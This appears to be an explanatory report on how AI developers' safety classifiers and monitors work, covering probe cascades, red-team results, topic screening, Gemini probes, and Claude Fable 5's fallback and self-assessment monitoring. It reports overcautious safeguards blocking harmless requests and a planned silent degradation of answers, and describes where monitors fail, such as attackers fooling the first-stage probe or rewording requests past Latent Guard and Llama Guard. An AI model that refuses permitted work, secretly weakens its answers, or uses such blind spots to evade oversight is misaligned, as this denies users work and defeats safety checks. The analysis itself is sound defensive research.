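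The production system ran in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, meaning its classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about 0.9% of escalations would have ended in refusal. At these rates, the invented service would have 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals a day. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced 110 times as many refusals. Because the classifiers didn't affect users, the test couldn't measure how people would respond to them.

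### Combining scores from two classifiers

For each escalated exchange, the production system combines the logits of the probe and the final classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the two logits works only if they are on comparable scales. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, for a combined score of 1.3. If developers retrained the classifier and all its logits doubled, the combined score would fall to 0.4. The exchange would then pass a final threshold of 1 unflagged, although neither the probe nor the classifier had changed how it ranked exchanges.

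A constant shift does less damage. If rebalancing the classifier's training data raised all its logits by 11.5, every combined score would rise by about 5.2, and the operator could raise the final threshold to match. But this doesn't work if the system applies the same threshold to combined scores for some exchanges and to probe scores alone for others. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a design before building the production system. Its operator would have to put both kinds of score on the same scale.

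Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and averaging them let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, which probably slightly exaggerates the benefit. But equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the benefit.

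In the production system, the probe's score determines whether the larger classifier also checks an exchange, so someone who can fool the probe completely avoids that second check. When the larger classifier does run, the probe's score still makes up more than half of the final score.

### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

A probe that can stop a reply partway through has to score it after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently. The usual loss would penalise the probe for giving those openings low scores, which would teach it to raise the scores of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss:

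$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, $\ell$ is the logarithmic loss, and $\bar z_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits.

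Suppose a probe assigns logits of −4, −4 and 3 to three points in an exchange. Their weights in the loss are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.7 under equal weights, because the low scores on the harmless opening add almost nothing. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. This higher penalty makes sense because one high score is enough to interrupt a reply.

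The researchers tested the weighting and the averaging, setting each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Either technique alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most. Because all the versions had the same false positive rate, the improvement came from better ranking rather than a looser threshold.

### Refusal rates and red-team results

The table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

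| System | Computing overhead, relative to last generation | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

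The 0.073% refusal rate for the last-generation system is for a version that Cunningham and colleagues built for their comparison, with thresholds set on WildChat. Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of 0.38% for the original system in 2025. The thresholds may explain much of the difference, but the classifiers and traffic may have differed too.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the production system's refusal rate is 87% lower, which is correct relative to 0.38%. Relative to 0.073%, it is about 32% lower. The production system refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade, and its clearest advantage over those two is that it uses less compute.

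The rates also show that a threshold set on public data can carry over poorly to live traffic. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier both had a budget of 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. Both stayed below the budget, but a system tuned this way could also exceed it.

The red-team results are encouraging but imprecise. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the production system, so the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the rate measured for the previous generation. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable to the production system. The comparison is weaker still because attempts by the same person aren't independent and the researchers changed the target questions and rewards between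 rounds.

No red-teamer found a single attack that made the production system answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives. The earlier two-stage cascade had a similar record in its bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore doesn't rule out that one exists.

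### Screening by topic

OpenAI first screens content by topic rather than for suspicious behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor decides whether it is dangerous.

The topic classifier in the earlier comparison of metrics shows how a classifier that is useless for blocking can still be good at screening. It caught all 100 harmful exchanges but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while the phrase classifier caught 70 and raised 10,000 false flags. If the system flags only exchanges that pass both classifiers' thresholds, it still catches 70. If the two classifiers' false positives are independent, it raises only about 1,000 false flags, because the topic classifier would clear nine-tenths of the phrase classifier's mistakes.

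Screening by topic saves less if most of the phrase classifier's mistakes already involve dangerous subjects. It also sends biology students' questions to the more compute-intensive monitor, whereas Anthropic's probe is designed to detect attempts to get past safeguards. But topics can be easier to recognise than intentions, and a request for a biological weapon is still about biology even when it is worded politely. Topic screening is weakest when a user disguises the subject.

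Screening also lets the final monitor have a higher false positive rate on the traffic it sees. If the screen passes on only biology questions, and these make up a tenth of harmless traffic, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones has a false positive rate of only 0.1% on all harmless traffic. This should help reasoning monitors, which perform poorly at strict false positive rates, but it doesn't remove the problem because harmless biology questions are harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

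### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed for Gemini users. The paper's cascade applies two thresholds to the same probe score. It lets through requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger language model for a decision.

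In this design, the probe can produce false positives that the larger model never checks. If 0.2% of harmless requests score above the upper threshold, the system's false positive rate is at least 0.2%, however good the larger model is. In return, the larger model doesn't have to process requests that the probe scores as clearly harmful.

To choose a threshold for the probe alone, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary harmless prompts and 5 on the miss rate. In the test results, the false positive rate for harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because the researchers considered occasional false flags there acceptable.

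These weights apply to rates, so the number of false flags that count as much as one miss depends on the base rate. At the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is 100,000 exchanges a day, and one percentage point of misses is one exchange. With weights of 50 and 5, 100,000 false flags are as bad as ten misses, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false flags. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make one miss count as much as only 100 false flags. An operator borrowing the weights should check that they imply the ratio it wants at its own base rate.

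The table gives error rates for a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens, for the probe the researchers selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
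| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A short attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the average score over all tokens, which explains why the linear probe missed almost all such attacks. The selected probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

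Taking a maximum creates a different threshold problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each ten-token window of harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. The classifier would then wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless 10,000-token prompts and about 8.6% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. In the study, one probe that summed several maxima wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of very long ones. An operator that accepts long prompts should therefore measure false positives at different lengths.

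Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cascade with about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost also did better than Flash alone. But the error bars were wide and overlapped at most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Sending too many requests to Flash increased the error, which is plausible because Flash wrongly flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe.

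Even the better classifiers would work poorly as the only defence. At the hypothetical service, a false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 70,000 false flags a day. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a milder response to flagged requests and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. When one of these triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. For developers using Anthropic's main API, the default is to block the request and give a reason, but they can choose automatic fallback.

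When a flag is false, an app user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, while a developer may get no answer at all. As the earlier comparison of actions showed, an intervention that does less harm when the flag is false justifies a lower threshold. Fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't complete the harmful request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

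In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later said that it had deliberately given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models, accepting more false positives to be more confident of catching harmful requests.

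The 5% figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* study because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had ten exchanges, triggers in 5% of sessions could mean triggers on anywhere from 0.5% of exchanges (one per affected session) to 5% (every exchange in those sessions). The 5% figure also includes correct flags.

False flags can also be concentrated in a few fields even when the average rate is low. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or computer security and the classifiers triggered in all of them, Anthropic could truthfully report a rate below 5% while people in those fields never got a full session with the new model. Critics' examples suggest that the false flags were unevenly distributed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered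 a switch to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal response. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, was 100%.

These cases show that a model can be almost impossible to test in some fields even when the average false positive rate is acceptable, though they aren't enough to determine that average.

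### The hidden safeguard against AI development

The strongest complaints concerned a safeguard Anthropic planned at launch, which would make Fable 5 less effective on requests related to frontier AI development without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

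Anthropic's reason was that Claude could speed up other developers in building dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It said the classifiers narrowly targeted work such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure for training large models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* acknowledges this but objects that Anthropic was withholding its latest capabilities specifically from AI research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling", and critics quoted by Understanding AI worried that academics couldn't measure the model properly or trust its answers.

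The 0.03% estimate didn't resolve the objection about trust. A user who knows that some answers may be secretly worse has to doubt good answers too, so a hidden intervention also does harm in exchanges it doesn't change.

Anthropic reversed the decision within days and moved these requests to visible fallback. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible safeguard could launch sooner and target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic said that choosing the invisible version had been "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Its explanation implies that the visible version needed a wider margin and would flag more harmless requests.

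### Later changes to Fable 5

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a policy under which the system allows, monitors or blocks cybersecurity requests. Monitoring lets the operator handle uncertain cases without interrupting the user. But Anthropic said its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic expected its August update to the biology safeguards, described earlier, to help most with everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting laboratory results. The large drop in biology fallbacks supports the critics' complaint that the launch safeguards caught many requests unnecessarily. The drop doesn't show that the strict launch was a mistake, because the alternatives were to delay the model or accept more risk while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

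Claude Opus 5, released in July, also sent fewer cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8 than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its probe screened every request, and a second stage checked what the probe flagged. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. Fallback rates measured at launch may therefore be out of date within weeks.

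### Self-assessment and offline review

In October 2026, news outlets described another Anthropic monitor, called self-assessment. After writing a reply, Claude gets a hidden instruction to evaluate the conversation. Business Today reports that the short assessment can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. The monitor had been running since June on a large share of traffic. It flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block anything.

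Each assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that each one uses about ten extra tokens and that together they add less than 2% to computing costs. It puts the increase from OpenAI's safeguards at up to 16%.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a heavier classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its reported false positive rate was 1%. If the hypothetical service blocked exchanges with that false positive rate, it would wrongly refuse 100,000 a day to stop at most 100 harmful ones. The 1% rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production cascade flagged for refusal.

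In offline review, users don't notice a false flag, and the operator has time to check it. But people can't read everything the monitor flags. Reviewing 100,000 false flags a day at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. A 1% rate is tolerable offline only if another automatic system narrows down the flags, or if reviewers start with high-priority cases and accounts that have several flags. Offline review also comes too late to stop an individual dangerous reply.

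The monitor is better suited to persistent misuse. Prothom Alo reports that in August the monitor identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to one customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% figure measures agreement with the heavier classifier, not the share of all harm detected. Suppose the heavier classifier catches 60 of the invented service's 100 harmful exchanges, and self-assessment flags 78% of those 60, or about 47. Self-assessment may catch none of the other 40 or all of them, so its detection rate could be from 47% to 87%.

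Two monitors can also agree on false positives. If the heavier classifier had the error rates of the invented service's lower threshold, about 10,000 of its 10,090 daily flags would be wrong, and another monitor could match 78% of its flags without catching a single harmful exchange. Anthropic's heavier classifier is probably far more precise than that, and the 94% agreement on high-priority conversations is more reassuring, but neither percentage measures the harm that both systems miss. If Anthropic also measured the 1% false positive rate against the heavier classifier, some of the apparent false positives could be real harm that only self-assessment detected.

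Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic's monitor detected 90% of certain fraud and cyberattack examples that researchers had left out of its training data. This result is more informative than agreement because researchers knew the examples were harmful, but it covers only the kinds of harm they thought to test. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the monitor may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade its safeguards. A disguised request that gets Claude to give a harmful answer may also cause it to classify that answer as harmless.

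Different monitors can share such blind spots. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, which reads a model's internal state, and Llama Guard 3 on harmful requests reworded to be persuasive. Both monitors let through 366 requests that Llama-3-8B answered, 411 that Gemma-3-12B answered and 568 that Qwen3-8B answered. Some of the answers may have been hedged or harmless, but a study that measured only agreement between the monitors would have counted all of these cases as successes.
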